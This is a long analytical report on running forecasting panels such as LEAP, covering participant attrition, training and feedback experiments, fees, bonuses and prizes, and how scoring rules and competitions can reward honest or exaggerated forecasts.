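Murphy and colleagues report that expert completions fell by 23% after the first wave and by 4% after the second. These percentages do not match the expert counts. A 23% fall to 277 would mean that 360 experts completed Wave 1, which is impossible if only 339 completed any of the three waves. The 4% is also slightly too low, because the average fall across the four expert groups, weighted by size, is about 5%.

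The two published percentages probably describe the whole panel, including superforecasters and the public, rather than the experts alone. Both fit the whole panel. With the same weighting, its participation fell by 4.0% after Wave 2. A 23% fall after Wave 1 would imply about 1,760 participants in that wave, just under the roughly 1,800 who completed at least one of the three waves. At most 339 experts can have completed Wave 1, so their number fell by no more than 18% before Wave 2.

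A loss of 4% per wave sounds small, but LEAP's organisers plan to run roughly monthly surveys for three years. If the panel loses the same proportion each time, the share left after 36 waves is

0.96³⁶ ≈ 0.23.

That would leave 78 of the 339 experts. At a rate of 5%, only 16% would remain. The mix of experts could also change. If economists kept leaving at 1.7% per wave and policy experts at 7.2%, the panel would keep 54% of its economists but only 7% of its policy experts. However, these two rates are based on only eight departures between Waves 2 and 3, one economist and seven policy experts. It would take several more waves to establish whether the groups consistently leave at different rates.

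Later evidence suggests that a loss of 4% per wave is about right for the panel's first year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 264 experts and superforecasters completed both Wave 1 in the summer of 2025 and Wave 8 in April and May 2026. At most 399 people in these two groups completed Wave 1, so retention was at least 66%. The groups had 335 people in Wave 2, and losing 4% in each of the next six waves would have left 262. That this is so close to 264 is partly luck, because the 264 excludes anyone who joined after Wave 1 and includes people who skipped surveys between Waves 1 and 8.

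General survey panels offer a benchmark for retention. The Dutch LISS panel, which began in 2007 with about 8,000 people from 5,000 households, loses roughly 10% a year, according to *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (2026), whereas a monthly loss of 4% adds up to 39% a year. Even slow attrition accumulates. The study's target group was 6,877 LISS members aged 18 to 45 who had answered a main survey before 2020, and researchers could determine the study's outcome for only 1,382 of them. LISS recruits new members from population registers every two years to stay representative. Any AI panel meant to last for years will need to do the same from its own list of experts.

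Ordinary online panels lose people much faster than LEAP did. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) describes a survey of 1,999 American adults on CloudResearch Connect, the platform that supplied LEAP's public sample. Of these, 1,399 (70.0%) returned a month later and 1,036 (51.8%) a month after that. Between the second and third waves, the survey lost 26% of its remaining participants, while LEAP's public sample lost 3.8%. LEAP had mostly invited people who had stuck with demanding multi-week studies, so a record of persistence may be as useful to an organiser as a record of accuracy.

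Organisers who lose touch with participants between surveys can expect to lose most of them. *Forecasting AI Progress* surveyed its AI researchers again after about three years, but could match old and new answers for only 49 of them, or 14% of the original group. That was too few to show much about how researchers' opinions had changed.

### Experiments on training and feedback

The strongest evidence on what improves a pool comes from random assignment, because people who choose to take a course or join a team may already have been keener. Chang and colleagues tested the project's short training module, which taught forecasters to look for comparable past cases, average independent estimates, revise in proportion to new evidence and watch for common biases. From the third season, it also covered political knowledge. Trained forecasters had better Brier scores than untrained ones in all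 four seasons, by 10–11% in the first, 12% in the second, 6% in the third and 7% in the fourth.

Training did not lead people to make more forecasts overall. In the final season, trained forecasters averaged 142 forecasts, compared with 149 for untrained forecasters, and the two groups were similarly close in most earlier seasons. Trained forecasters did return to the same question more often, making 3.11 forecasts per question in the final season compared with 2.53. Chang and colleagues found clear evidence in the first season, but not in the second or fourth, that this extra updating explained part of the gain in accuracy.

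They counted only people who attempted more than 30 questions, which complicates the comparison. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but if training discouraged some weaker forecasters from attempting that many, the trained group would look better for that reason alone. Anyone repeating the experiment should publish how many people started and finished in each condition. Those figures would also show whether training affects retention, which matters to an organiser as much as the gain in accuracy.

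Experience alone did little to improve accuracy. In the second season, untrained newcomers and untrained returners both had an average Brier score of 0.39, on a scale from 0 to 2. In the third, the returners did slightly worse, at 0.36 against 0.33. The comparison is somewhat unfair to returners because the project had promoted its best forecasters out of these groups. Still, an organiser who replaces experienced members with capable newcomers may not lose much accuracy. Turnover does more harm to a panel like LEAP, which depends on hearing from the same people again.

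Forecasters also respond to what the organiser chooses to judge. In an experiment with 1,850 people in its final season, the Good Judgment Project told some forecasters that it would judge them only on accuracy (outcome accountability), others that it would judge them only on method (process accountability), and a third group that it would weigh the two equally. Half of the method score depended on activity, such as how often people updated their forecasts, how many links they included and how many news stories they opened. Forecasters outside the experiment determined the other half by rating the written reasoning.

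Over 135 questions, the average forecast of the people judged on accuracy had a Brier score of 0.28, again on the scale from 0 to 2. The mixed group scored 0.30. The people judged on method scored 0.33, even though the project had built its activity score from behaviour that correlated with accuracy in earlier seasons. Organisers who reward activity directly may therefore get more updates and longer comments without getting better forecasts. Another group received no feedback and scored 0.41, but it had come through a different route and had no training, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to feedback.

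The experiment provides only a little evidence about retention. Between 3.5% and 6.5% of the people in each condition withdrew during an 18-day practice period, before any scores counted, and the project replaced them from a waiting list. The narrow range suggests that the form of accountability had little effect on early withdrawals. A practice period is an easy precaution regardless, because the people most likely to quit do so before they have contributed to the results.

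### Teams, effort and status

The evidence on most other explanations for staying is weaker, because organisers have rarely tested them by random assignment. Platforms favour teams, which improved accuracy in the Good Judgment Project's experiments, but their effect on retention is unclear. INFER paid some members a little to recruit and lead teams, and in 2023 those teams supplied 30% of its active forecasters. Across all its teams, INFER had 54% of its forecasters on a team that year and 43% in 2024. The teams may have kept some people from leaving, but they may also have brought in friends and students who came for one competition and had no plans to stay. To separate these effects, an organiser would have to compare the retention of people who joined in the same month with and without a team, ideally after assigning them at random.

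Long surveys ought to drive people away, and the XPT's losses fit that idea. LEAP's superforecasters took much longer over each survey than its experts and were still more likely to come back, but this doesn't show that length is harmless. They chose to spend the extra time, and people who enjoy a task will both spend longer on it and return to it. LEAP's organisers evidently regard length as a risk. They provide background data and interactive tools with each question to reduce the effort, and they tell experts to expect 30 to 40 minutes, slightly less than the median expert needs. Pew Research Center, which runs a large American opinion panel, aims for 10 to 15 minutes.

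Slow feedback may also discourage people. *By the numbers* (Burton, 2022) reports that INFER had 68 open questions in April 2022 and received 2,534 forecasts on them, but only three questions resolved that month. A forecaster could have worked hard all month and learned almost nothing about how accurate their forecasts were. The problem is worse for AI panels because so many of their questions concern 2030 or later. Adding questions that resolve within a few months would give members some results, and the supply of new questions would give them a reason to return. But neither INFER's activity figures nor LEAP's completion rates isolate the effect of new questions on retention.

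Apart from money, platforms mainly offer recognition. INFER awarded badges, asked strong forecasters to mentor others and invited its Pros to private sessions with experts and former intelligence officials. It also reset its rankings each January so that people who had done badly could start again. These rewards probably matter to people who join forecasting platforms, but they went largely to members who were already active. It would therefore be hard to tell whether badges improve retention by comparing members who have them with members who don't.

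Competing for status can also misdirect forecasters' effort. *Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting*, written by someone who had forecast on Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and Foretell, argues that forecasters have too little incentive to spend time on important questions or to collaborate. This is one person's experience, but a public ranking makes both complaints plausible. An hour on a hard question about AI policy may improve a forecaster's rank less than an hour spread over several easy ones, and a forecaster who shares a good argument helps rivals catch up. A platform could therefore have high participation while its forecasters neglect the questions that officials most need answered.

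Asking people why they left is worthwhile, but the most disaffected are the least likely to reply, and "too busy" is a polite answer that fits almost any reason. An organiser can learn more from a randomised experiment that varies one feature. For example, the organiser could send a 20-minute survey to a random half of the panel and a 40-minute one to the rest, then compare how many in each half complete the next wave.

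An expert panel may be too small for this experiment to give a clear result. Suppose the longer survey raises the loss per wave from 5% to 10%. With LEAP's 277 experts split into two equal groups, the standard error of the difference is about 3.2 percentage points, so a true five-point gap could easily be mistaken for chance. With the 1,022 members of the public, the standard error is about 1.6 points, and the gap would be fairly clear. A small expert panel would have to run the experiment over several waves, or test the change on the public first and assume that busy experts are at least as sensitive to survey length.

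## Paying forecasters: fees, bonuses and what the experiments found

Pay is one of the easiest features of a forecasting pool to change, and it can affect who joins, how long they stay and how carefully they forecast. A payment that improves one of these may not improve the others. A fee that attracts busy experts may not make them forecast more carefully, and a large accuracy prize may improve a few people's forecasts while everyone else loses interest.

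Pay can affect who joins, who stays and how much care they take, and these effects are easy to confuse. Suppose a platform starts paying its members and its average Brier score improves from 0.22 to 0.19. The members may be working harder, or the money may have attracted better forecasters or kept good ones who would otherwise have left. An organiser can separate these effects by varying when and to whom the offer goes, though few have made such clean comparisons. Mentioning pay in a random half of the invitations shows its effect on joining. Making an unadvertised offer to a random half of the people who have already joined shows its effect on staying. Rewarding accuracy on a random half of the questions shows its effect on care, provided that people do not simply neglect the other half.

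### Working without pay

The best-known evidence that forecasters don't need much money comes from American football. Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, compared two online markets over the 2003–04 season and found that the play-money prices on NewsFutures predicted games as well as the real-money prices on TradeSports. Both markets were also accurate. The economist Siemroth recounts that two mock entrants that copied the markets' prices came sixth and eighth in a forecasting contest with almost 2,000 participants.

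The researchers suggested that two effects had cancelled out. Real money may give people more reason to look for information. But in a play-money market, traders can become rich only by predicting correctly, so the people with the most influence on the price tend to be the best informed.

However, Servan-Schreiber, who ran NewsFutures, recalls in a 2026 column in Jewish World Review that it gave very modest cash prizes to its best performers. Luckner (2007), in *Prediction Markets*, reports that Rosenbloom and Notz later compared the same two markets and confirmed the result for football, but found the real-money market significantly more accurate on events outside sport. TradeSports also charged a fee on each transaction and may have had more or fewer traders, so neither study isolates the effect of money. Still, the result for events outside sport is probably the better guide for AI policy,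 because many people follow football for pleasure and few follow data-centre electricity use that way.

The usual problem with volunteers is getting enough work from them. SciCast, which IARPA funded and described as the world's largest forecasting tournament on science and technology, began without paying anyone. By May 2014 it had 473 questions but averaged fewer than 60 forecasts and comments a day, at best one per question every eight days. *Scaling-Up the Crowd* (Difallah, Catasta and colleagues, 2014) cites a comparison from ordinary crowd work in which volunteers and paid workers produced similar quality, but the paid group finished sooner. In forecasting, slow work means the aggregate forecast lags behind the news.

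### Participation fees

A participation fee pays for completed forecasts, whatever their accuracy. The organiser gets answers on a schedule and at a predictable cost. LEAP, the monthly AI panel, works mainly this way. Murphy and colleagues pay experts $2,000 and superforecasters $1,000 for a full year of 12 surveys, and members of the public $8 a survey. Dividing the fees by the median time each group spent gives these hourly rates:

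| Group | Fee per survey | Median time | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | $166.67 | 44 minutes | $227 |
| Superforecasters | $83.33 | 90 minutes | $56 |
| General public | $8.00 | 29 minutes | $17 |

The true hourly rates are probably lower, because the survey's timer stops when a respondent leaves the page, even to do research. An expert who spent another half hour reading elsewhere would have earned about $135 an hour. Murphy and colleagues put the public's pay at $13.71 an hour, which works out to 35 minutes per survey.

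Experts therefore earn about four times as much per hour as superforecasters, yet the superforecasters were much more likely to accept the invitation, and a slightly smaller share of them dropped out between the second and third surveys. The extra money may still be useful, because experts have better-paid uses for their time and many might have refused $56 an hour. LEAP would have to offer different fees to randomly chosen experts to test this. Its fee gives people little reason to stay for the long term, since an expert who leaves after five surveys keeps the full rate for all five.

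The Hybrid Forecasting Competition, an IARPA programme that combined human and machine forecasts, paid fees on a much larger scale. *Anchor Attention for Hybrid Crowd Forecasts Aggregation* (Huang, Abeliuk and colleagues, 2020) describes an early season in which crowd workers received $16 for two hours' work, with no bonus for accuracy, and were invited to return each week. The 2,240 forecasters made 98,258 forecasts, with a median of 32 per person and a mean of 44. The most active person made 1,339. That person may have been unusually keen, or may have rushed because the fee didn't depend on accuracy.

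*Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2019 season in which 547 crowd workers received $20 for each weekly session of at least five forecasts. Where possible, three of the five had to be updates of earlier forecasts, so the fee paid directly for keeping the aggregate current. Workers could make more than five forecasts but earned nothing extra for them. They averaged 134 forecasts each over eight months, three times the mean of the earlier season.

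That increase can't all be attributed to the larger fee, because the 2019 organisers also recruited only people with experience of long-running studies and added prizes for accuracy. The group made 73,293 forecasts, so it completed at most 14,658 paid sessions, and fees totalled at most about $293,000, or $4 per forecast.

People paid a fee are tempted to do the minimum. In 2019 the organisers read forecasters' written justifications and, mid-season, removed people whose answers were poor. On an open platform, one person may also open several accounts to collect several fees. The Social Science Prediction Platform restricts its offers to researchers and allows each person one account. Under its 2022 scheme, it also confirmed people's status before paying them. Organisers should include the staff time for these checks in the cost of the forecasts.

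### Milestone bonuses

A milestone bonus is a lump sum for completing a set number of tasks. Difallah and colleagues tested it against other schemes on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short paid tasks. Workers matched product names, sorted photographs of butterflies by species or searched for companies' customer-service numbers. The researchers recruited 50 workers for each batch and recorded how many items each completed before leaving. The maximum was 50 items for the first two tasks and 20 for the third.

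The schemes divided a fixed bonus budget differently: equally across items, more at the start, more towards the end, at random, or in lump sums at milestones. On all three tasks, the most workers finished the batch when bonuses came at milestones. Equal bonuses, the standard arrangement on such sites, retained workers poorly throughout. Rising pay did worst on the product and butterfly tasks, probably because workers felt underpaid at the start and left before the rates improved. Higher pay at the start worked better than equal or rising pay on the butterfly task, which people first had to learn. A forecasting platform might pay newcomers more for their first few surveys, while they are learning to express their beliefs as probabilities.

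In a second test, workers could correct up to ten English essays, and each essay needed three workers. One group received 20 cents per essay and another received 34 cents. A third received 20 cents per essay plus bonuses of 20, 40 and 80 cents after the third, sixth and tenth essays. These bonuses shifted pay from people who left early to people who stayed. Someone who corrected all ten essays earned $3.40 under either the 34-cent rate or the bonus scheme, but someone who stopped after five earned $1.70 at the 34-cent rate and only $1.20 with bonuses.

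Over five runs, the milestone group finished 33% faster on average than the group paid a flat 20 cents. The group paid a flat 34 cents was faster still, but it used the whole extra budget of $4.20 per run, whereas the milestone scheme used $2.44. The higher flat rate helped mainly by attracting more workers, while the milestones got more work from each worker. This suggests that an organiser who struggles to recruit could consider a higher fee first, and one who loses people after a few surveys could try milestones.

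These tasks took from 15 seconds to five minutes each, and a bar showed workers how close they were to the next bonus. In a monthly panel, people would have to wait months for the same reward. Research on longer studies points in the same direction but relies on what workers say they want. *In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023) surveyed crowd workers about studies with repeated sessions and recommends partial payments along the way, with bonuses as an option. It also found that workers fear having their performance measured, which could make an accuracy bonus less attractive to them than a bonus for finishing.

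The Social Science Prediction Platform has tried several versions of this idea. Its launch offer, described in its *Forecasting Challenge*, was a $25 gift card for each of the first 200 graduate students to complete ten surveys. Its *Forecaster Incentives* (2022) describes a scheme that paid $100 for every ten surveys, up to $500 per person, and a further $500 to each of the 20 people who completed the most in a year. Progress towards the next ten surveys carried over from month to month. Because the top-20 bonus rewarded volume, it could have tempted someone to rush through surveys in the final weeks.

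That scheme ended in September 2023. Under the Social Science Prediction Platform's current 80% rule, a panelist with 20 projects in a half-year must complete 16 to earn the $200, or $12.50 per project, compared with $10 under the old scheme. A panelist who completes 15 gets nothing but would have earned $100 under the old scheme.

The new rule should produce better coverage because panelists can skip only four projects in 20 and so cannot answer just the easy or familiar ones. But anyone who skips a fifth project has no financial reason to continue until the next half-year. The platform shows panelists their progress and emails those who are likely to miss the target, which helps only if the warning arrives in time. Paying a smaller amount at 50% and the rest at 80% would reduce the problem. Because the platform replaced one scheme with another instead of randomly assigning people to them,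 it cannot easily tell how much either one affected retention.

### Accuracy bonuses and prize pools

An accuracy bonus rises with a forecaster's score. A prize pool also rewards accuracy, but usually pays only the people at the top of a ranking. Luckner tested a version of each against a fixed payment during the 2006 football World Cup. Sixty students at the University of Karlsruhe were split into three groups of 20, and each group traded in its own play-money market on the last 20 matches. For each match, traders could buy shares in a win for either team or in a draw, and each share in the correct outcome paid 100 units of play money. Payments averaged €50 per student in every group, but each group had a different rule for dividing the money.

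| Payment | How the group divided it | Matches in which the favourite outcome occurred | Average price of the actual outcome | Correlation between price and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank prizes | €500, €300 and €200 for the top three | 9 of 20 | 51.65 | 0.84 |
| Fixed payment | €50 each | 7 of 20 | 40.83 | 0.34 |
| Performance pay | In proportion to final holdings | 4 of 20 | 26.64 | 0.19 |

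The group paid for performance did worse than someone picking one of the three outcomes at random, though Luckner had expected performance pay to produce the best forecasts and fixed pay the worst. Luckner attributes the result to risk aversion. Those students started with an endowment worth €50 and could lose some of it with each trade, so they were unwilling to pay much for any share. Students competing for rank prizes had nothing to lose by bidding high, and students on a fixed payment received the same amount however they traded.

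The prices support this explanation. The three prices for a match should add up to about 100, and they did in the other two groups, but in the performance group the total averaged 53.30. Scaling the prices up so that this total reached 100 would raise the average price of the actual outcome from 26.64 to about 50, close to the figure for rank prizes. Scaling would not change which outcome had the highest price, though, so something besides low prices must explain why the performance group picked so few winners.

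The gap between nine correct favourites and four could easily have been luck, since there were only twenty matches. Each scheme also had only one group, so a few students who knew a lot about football could have made the difference. The published account, *How to Pay Traders in Information Markets* (Luckner and Weinhardt, 2007), covers the same kind of small field experiment with three payment schemes and does not amount to a second test. Luckner also cautions that an open real-money market would attract people who like risk, and performance pay might work much better for them.

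Other evidence is more favorable to accuracy bonuses. Murphy and colleagues cite earlier research in which people forecast more accurately when a proper scoring rule determined their reward than when nothing did. Outside forecasting, *How different incentives reduce scientific misinformation online* (Ronzani, 2024) reports an experiment in which 3,999 people judged whether posts on a simulated social media site were scientifically valid. Telling them how often previous raters had succeeded improved their accuracy, but a monetary bonus improved it more. In that task, though, the right answer already existed and people could find it with a little extra checking, whereas an extra hour on a question about AI in 2035 may improve accuracy much less.

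Paying for accuracy may modestly improve scientists' forecasts of each other's work. Liu, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Markets*, review studies in which researchers predicted whether 104 published findings would hold up when somebody repeated the experiment. Participants first answered a survey with no reward for accuracy, then traded in markets that paid according to the result. The markets predicted 73% of the outcomes correctly. The survey averages were somewhat less accurate but closely correlated with the market prices. The reward may explain part of that small gap, but participants may also have done better in the markets because they traded after the survey and could learn from one another's prices.

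Liu and colleagues also ran Replication Markets, a much larger project funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Most of its questions would never resolve, because other teams planned to repeat only about 250 of some 3,000 studies. The organisers therefore supplemented the markets with a method that could reward survey answers before the outcome was known, or even if it never was. In the first round, 508 people qualified to take part and 218 traded, making 1,729 trades on 300 claims. Later the project had more than 1,500 eligible people but only about 150 active ones, so the active share fell from 43% to about 10%. The prospect of a reward evidently got people to register, but it did not keep most of them trading.

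The 2019 Hybrid Forecasting Competition added accuracy awards to its $20 weekly fee. At the middle and end of the season, forecasters who had taken part often enough could win $200, $100 or $50 from a fixed pool, depending on their average Brier score. The top award equalled ten weeks' fees, enough to matter to participants, while the weekly fee gave people with no chance of winning a reason to continue. The Social Science Prediction Platform spreads its bonus more widely, paying an extra $300 to anyone who completes both half-years and finishes in the top half for accuracy. This raises their pay for the year from $400 to $700. The bonus gives people near the middle a strong reason to improve, but someone comfortably in the top half earns no more by doing better. LEAP awards prizes for the best written reasoning as well as for accuracy. Human and AI judges together score the reasoning, and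 the organisers keep the criteria secret so that panelists cannot tailor their answers to them.

SciCast's last and largest contest used a steeper prize structure. According to Overcoming Bias' *SciCast Pays Huge*, the 15 most accurate forecasters over four months would each receive a $2,250 gift card, and the next 135 would each receive a $225 one. The announcement put the total at $86,000, but the prizes it listed add up to about $64,000. About half the questions were eligible at any one time, so that the organisers could compare accuracy on eligible and ineligible questions.

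This design was sensible, but if forecasters moved their effort from ineligible questions to eligible ones, accuracy on the eligible ones would look better even if nobody worked harder overall. The organisers would also need to compare accuracy on both sets with accuracy before the contest. Moving up one place was worth $2,025 to someone ranked 16th and nothing to someone ranked 100th. Prizes that rise this steeply with rank can also tempt people to report something other than what they believe.

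### Does money crowd out enthusiasm?

Some organisers avoid paying volunteers because they fear *crowding out*, in which people who forecast for interest or public benefit may start to see it as a job once they are paid, and then do less of it, especially if the pay is low or stops. Luckner cites Gneezy and Rustichini's *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000) as evidence that money does not always improve performance. The economist Robin Hanson met the same objection while working on SciCast. In *SciCast Pays Out Big!*, on Overcoming Bias, he described scepticism about paying people as widespread in academia and government, and announced a trial to test it.

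For four weeks in May and June 2014, SciCast offered badges on Wednesdays, $25 gift cards on Fridays, and both on Tuesdays. On each of those days it would reward 60 valid forecasts or comments chosen at random. At the usual level of activity, nearly every contribution would win. If activity rose to 600 contributions a day, each would have a one-in-ten chance of winning, worth an average of $2.50 on gift-card days. The eight gift-card days would cost at most $12,000.

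If cash undermined the satisfaction of earning a badge, Tuesdays should have been less active than Wednesdays. But the design could not rule out some simpler explanations. A member who meant to forecast on Thursday could wait until Friday, which would make the gift card look effective without adding any forecasts. The trial was also too short to show whether people lost interest after the payments ended, which should be an organiser's biggest worry. Hanson's posts describe the designs of the SciCast trials but not their results, so they do not settle the argument.

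Research on other kinds of volunteering gives some reassurance. Diekert, Munzinger and colleagues (2023) found in *Explicit incentives increase citizen science recordings* that volunteers recorded more observations when they had an explicit incentive. Difallah and colleagues also cite a study of crowd work in which money motivated people better than non-monetary rewards. But crowd workers, like the workers in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, came for the money, so they had little enthusiasm to lose. Expert panelists and long-standing members of a volunteer platform might be more likely to lose enthusiasm when paid if they see their participation as a public service.

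The football markets show that people can forecast well for very little money. They are sometimes taken as evidence on this point too, but they don't show how those people would have behaved if someone had paid them and then stopped. To find out, a volunteer platform could choose several hundred active members, pay a random half of them for six months, and count everyone's forecasts for the next six months. If the formerly paid members then made fewer forecasts than the others, crowding out would be the likely reason.

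Existing data could provide a partial answer sooner. Benjamin and colleagues made the 2019 season's forecasts public, and members of that pool could make unpaid forecasts after their five paid ones. A researcher could count how many people did so each week. Frequent extra forecasts would show that people paid a fee keep some interest in forecasting, but not how much they would have had without the fee.

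### What a three-year panel would cost

The choice of scheme affects the budget in ways that are easy to miss. Consider a panel like LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year project. It starts with 300 experts, runs 36 monthly surveys and loses 4% of its remaining members after each one. The average expert then completes

(1 − 0.96³⁶) / 0.04 ≈ 19.2 surveys.

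At LEAP's fee of $166.67, the experts cost about $962,000. Adding 60 superforecasters and 1,000 members of the public at LEAP's rates, with the same attrition, would bring the total to about $1.21 million. This total excludes staff, prizes and recruiting replacements.

Suppose the organiser instead pays experts $100 a survey plus $800 for completing all 12 in a year. Someone who stays for the full year still earns $2,000, but someone who leaves after six surveys gets $600 rather than $1,000. The table shows the results if the bonus doesn't change attrition and if it cuts the monthly loss from 4% to 2%. The 2% rate is only an illustration, since no experiment has measured the effect of such a bonus on an expert panel.

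| Scheme | Monthly loss | Surveys completed | Total paid to experts | Cost per survey | Experts in the last survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $166.67 fee | 4% | 5,775 | $962,000 | $167 | 72 |
| $100 fee and $800 bonus | 4% | 5,775 | $882,000 | $153 | 72 |
| $100 fee and $800 bonus | 2% | 7,752 | $1,237,000 | $160 | 148 |

If the bonus doesn't improve retention, the organiser saves about $80,000 compared with the flat fee, all of it by paying less to people who leave partway through a year. If it does, the panel ends with twice as many experts as under the flat fee but costs $275,000 more, because more people stay and are paid. An organiser with a fixed budget of $962,000 would have to start with about 233 experts instead of 300, but about 115 would remain at the end, compared with 72 under the flat fee.

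A smaller fee could also put people off joining. At the median completion time of 44 minutes, $100 a survey comes to $136 an hour before the bonus, and experts who doubt they will last the year may ignore the bonus. If those doubters are mostly the busiest people, the panel will lose some of the lab employees and senior researchers who are already the hardest to recruit. The requirement to complete all 12 surveys makes this worse, because an expert who misses one month loses $800 on top of that month's fee and has no bonus to work towards until the following year. Requiring only ten of the 12 would cost a little more but would let people take a holiday without losing the bonus.

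## Designing scores and prizes that reward honest reports

A proper scoring rule encourages honesty only among forecasters who want a good average score. When a prize goes to first place, the forecast most likely to win it often differs from what the forecaster believes. Public rankings, titles and careless averaging of scores over time can also distort forecasts.

### Why a first prize rewards exaggeration

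Suppose ten people forecast a single event. The organiser will pay $1,000 to whoever gets the best Brier score, choosing at random if there is a tie. All ten believe the event is 70% likely, and if they all say so, each has a 10% chance of the prize. The table shows what happens if one reports 71% instead.

| Report | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Expected score | Chance of the prize |
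|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (nine people) | 0.0900 | 0.4900 | 0.2100 | 3.3% each |
| 71% (one person) | 0.0841 | 0.5041 | 0.2101 | 70% |

The tenth person's expected score worsens by only 0.0001, but that person now wins alone whenever the event happens, so their expected winnings rise from $100 to $700.

The other nine can do the same, so the reports climb. If all ten reach 100%, they tie whatever happens and each has a 10% chance of winning, but anyone who switches to a lower number has a 30% chance of winning alone. One stable outcome is for seven people to report 100% and three to report 0%, because each then has a 10% chance of winning and nobody can improve it by switching. An honest report of 70% would never win. The mean of these ten reports is still 70%, but the median is 100%, so an organiser who uses the median to guard against outliers would publish a badly wrong forecast.

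*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2007 model by Lichtendahl and Winkler of two forecasters who want a good score but also value a bonus for beating each other. Lichtendahl and Winkler found that competing for rank typically leads to more extreme reports. For example, suppose a forecaster believes an event is 80% likely and faces a rival who reports 90%. If the forecaster honestly reports 80%, they win only if the event doesn't happen, which they believe has a 20% chance. Reporting anything above 90% raises their chance of winning to 80%.

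For numerical questions, a small distortion may give a forecaster the best chance of winning. If three people think every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, each one's honest report is the average, 0.5. When the closest report wins, one who reports slightly less than 0.5 while the others are honest wins almost half the time instead of a third. Reporting 0 would win only a quarter of the time. In other contests, a bolder guess may be better. Sempere's *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* describes a single-prize contest that asked about Biden's margin in Georgia. A close race was the most likely result, but an extreme answer may have had a better chance of winning because most entrants had given answers near the middle.

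Some people do play this way. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on Kaggle, a data science competition site, to predict American college basketball games. He told Kaggle that he had modelled his rivals' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a top-five finish. His account doesn't show how common such behaviour is.

Exaggeration may not always harm the aggregate. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 model in which simple averages were more accurate when forecasts were strategic than when they were honest. Averages of honest forecasts tend to be too cautious, which is also the argument for extremizing. But extremizing forecasts that competition has already exaggerated can overcorrect. If competition has pushed a group's average from 70% to 84%, extremizing with an exponent of 2 raises it to about 96%.

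### The leader's incentive to hedge

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) shows that misreporting can improve a forecaster's chance of winning even when a tournament has many questions, although many organisers assume otherwise. Even the strongest forecaster may want to move towards the others. In the paper's example, one person knows the true probability of every event, while the rest know nothing and report 50%. The expert has a better chance of winning by reporting numbers about halfway between the truth and 50% than by reporting the true probabilities.

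If the expert knows that each event is 90% likely, an honest report earns a Brier score of 0.01 when the event happens and 0.81 when it doesn't, while everyone else reports 50% and scores 0.25. The expert then falls behind if more than 30% of the events fail to happen. Reporting 70% raises that limit to 40%. Over ten questions against one uninformed rival, this raises the expert's chance of winning from about 96% to 99% but worsens the expected Brier score from 0.09 to 0.13. Monroe and colleagues compare the expert to a team playing safe to protect a lead late in a match. The aggregate loses some of its best information when experts shade their reports this way.

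Hedging always helps in this example, but it helps very little when there are many questions. Over 100 questions, the honest expert would lose less than once in a million tournaments, so a forecaster motivated by the prize would have almost no reason to hedge.

Monroe and colleagues also prove that two evenly matched forecasters will be roughly honest if each is unsure what the other will report and has roughly a 20% to 80% chance of winning. Halving their upper limit on dishonesty takes about 16 times as many questions, and the result no longer applies if one forecaster takes a clear lead. With several strong contenders, each has to beat the best of the others, so the researchers expect forecasters to exaggerate again. They suggest showing less of the leaderboard during a contest, though this would also remove feedback that may keep people interested.

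Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, used simulations to estimate how much forecasters gain by distorting their forecasts. In a five-question tournament with 30 rivals, a forecaster who knew the exact probability distribution behind every answer finished in the top three 13.5% of the time by reporting honestly. Distorting one forecast raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. Sempere and Lawsen tried many distortions and reported the best, so luck probably inflated the gain a little. Beyond about ten questions, distorting a single forecast gained much less.

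In a simulated tournament with ten yes-or-no questions, skilled forecasters who moved their most uncertain answer to 0% or 100% at random reached the top five most often. Equally skilled but honest forecasters came last of the four groups, behind even the unskilled ones. A small tournament like this is therefore a poor way to choose members for an expert panel.

### Replacing the first prize with a lottery

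Witkowski and colleagues prove that no competition can always give forecasters a strict incentive to be honest unless it picks the winner partly at random. Without randomness, a small change to a forecast often leaves the winner unchanged, so the forecaster loses nothing by making it. Their solution, the Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism (ELF), works as follows for one event:

1. Once the outcome is known, the organiser gives each forecaster a score between 0 and 1, such as 1 minus the Brier score.
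2. Each of the *n* forecasters starts with a 1/*n* chance of winning.
3. The organiser adjusts that chance according to how the forecaster's score compares with the average of everyone else's:

   chance = (1/*n*) × (1 + own score − average of the others' scores).

4. A random draw using these chances picks the winner.

When there are several events, the organiser averages each person's chances of winning across them and makes one draw. Honest reporting then gives every forecaster their best chance of winning, whatever the others report. In the ten-person example, reporting 71% instead of 70% lowers the forecaster's chance from 10% to 9.999%. The most accurate forecaster always has a higher chance of winning than anyone else.

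The drawback is that luck largely decides who wins. Nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/*n*, so the best forecaster in a pool of 100 has at most a 2% chance. Differences between forecasters' chances are usually much smaller. If one of ten people has an average Brier score of 0.15 and the rest average 0.20, the best has a 10.5% chance and each of the others 9.9%. Such a small advantage gives forecasters little reason to spend a weekend on research. For two forecasters and one event, Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild technical conditions, no mechanism that rewards honest reports can pick the better forecaster more reliably than this one.

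A variant called I-ELF holds a separate draw for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most draws. As the number of independent events grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win. For I-ELF to reward honest reports, forecasters must also believe that learning about one event would tell them nothing about another. That is unlikely for AI questions, because faster progress would change the answers to many of them at once.

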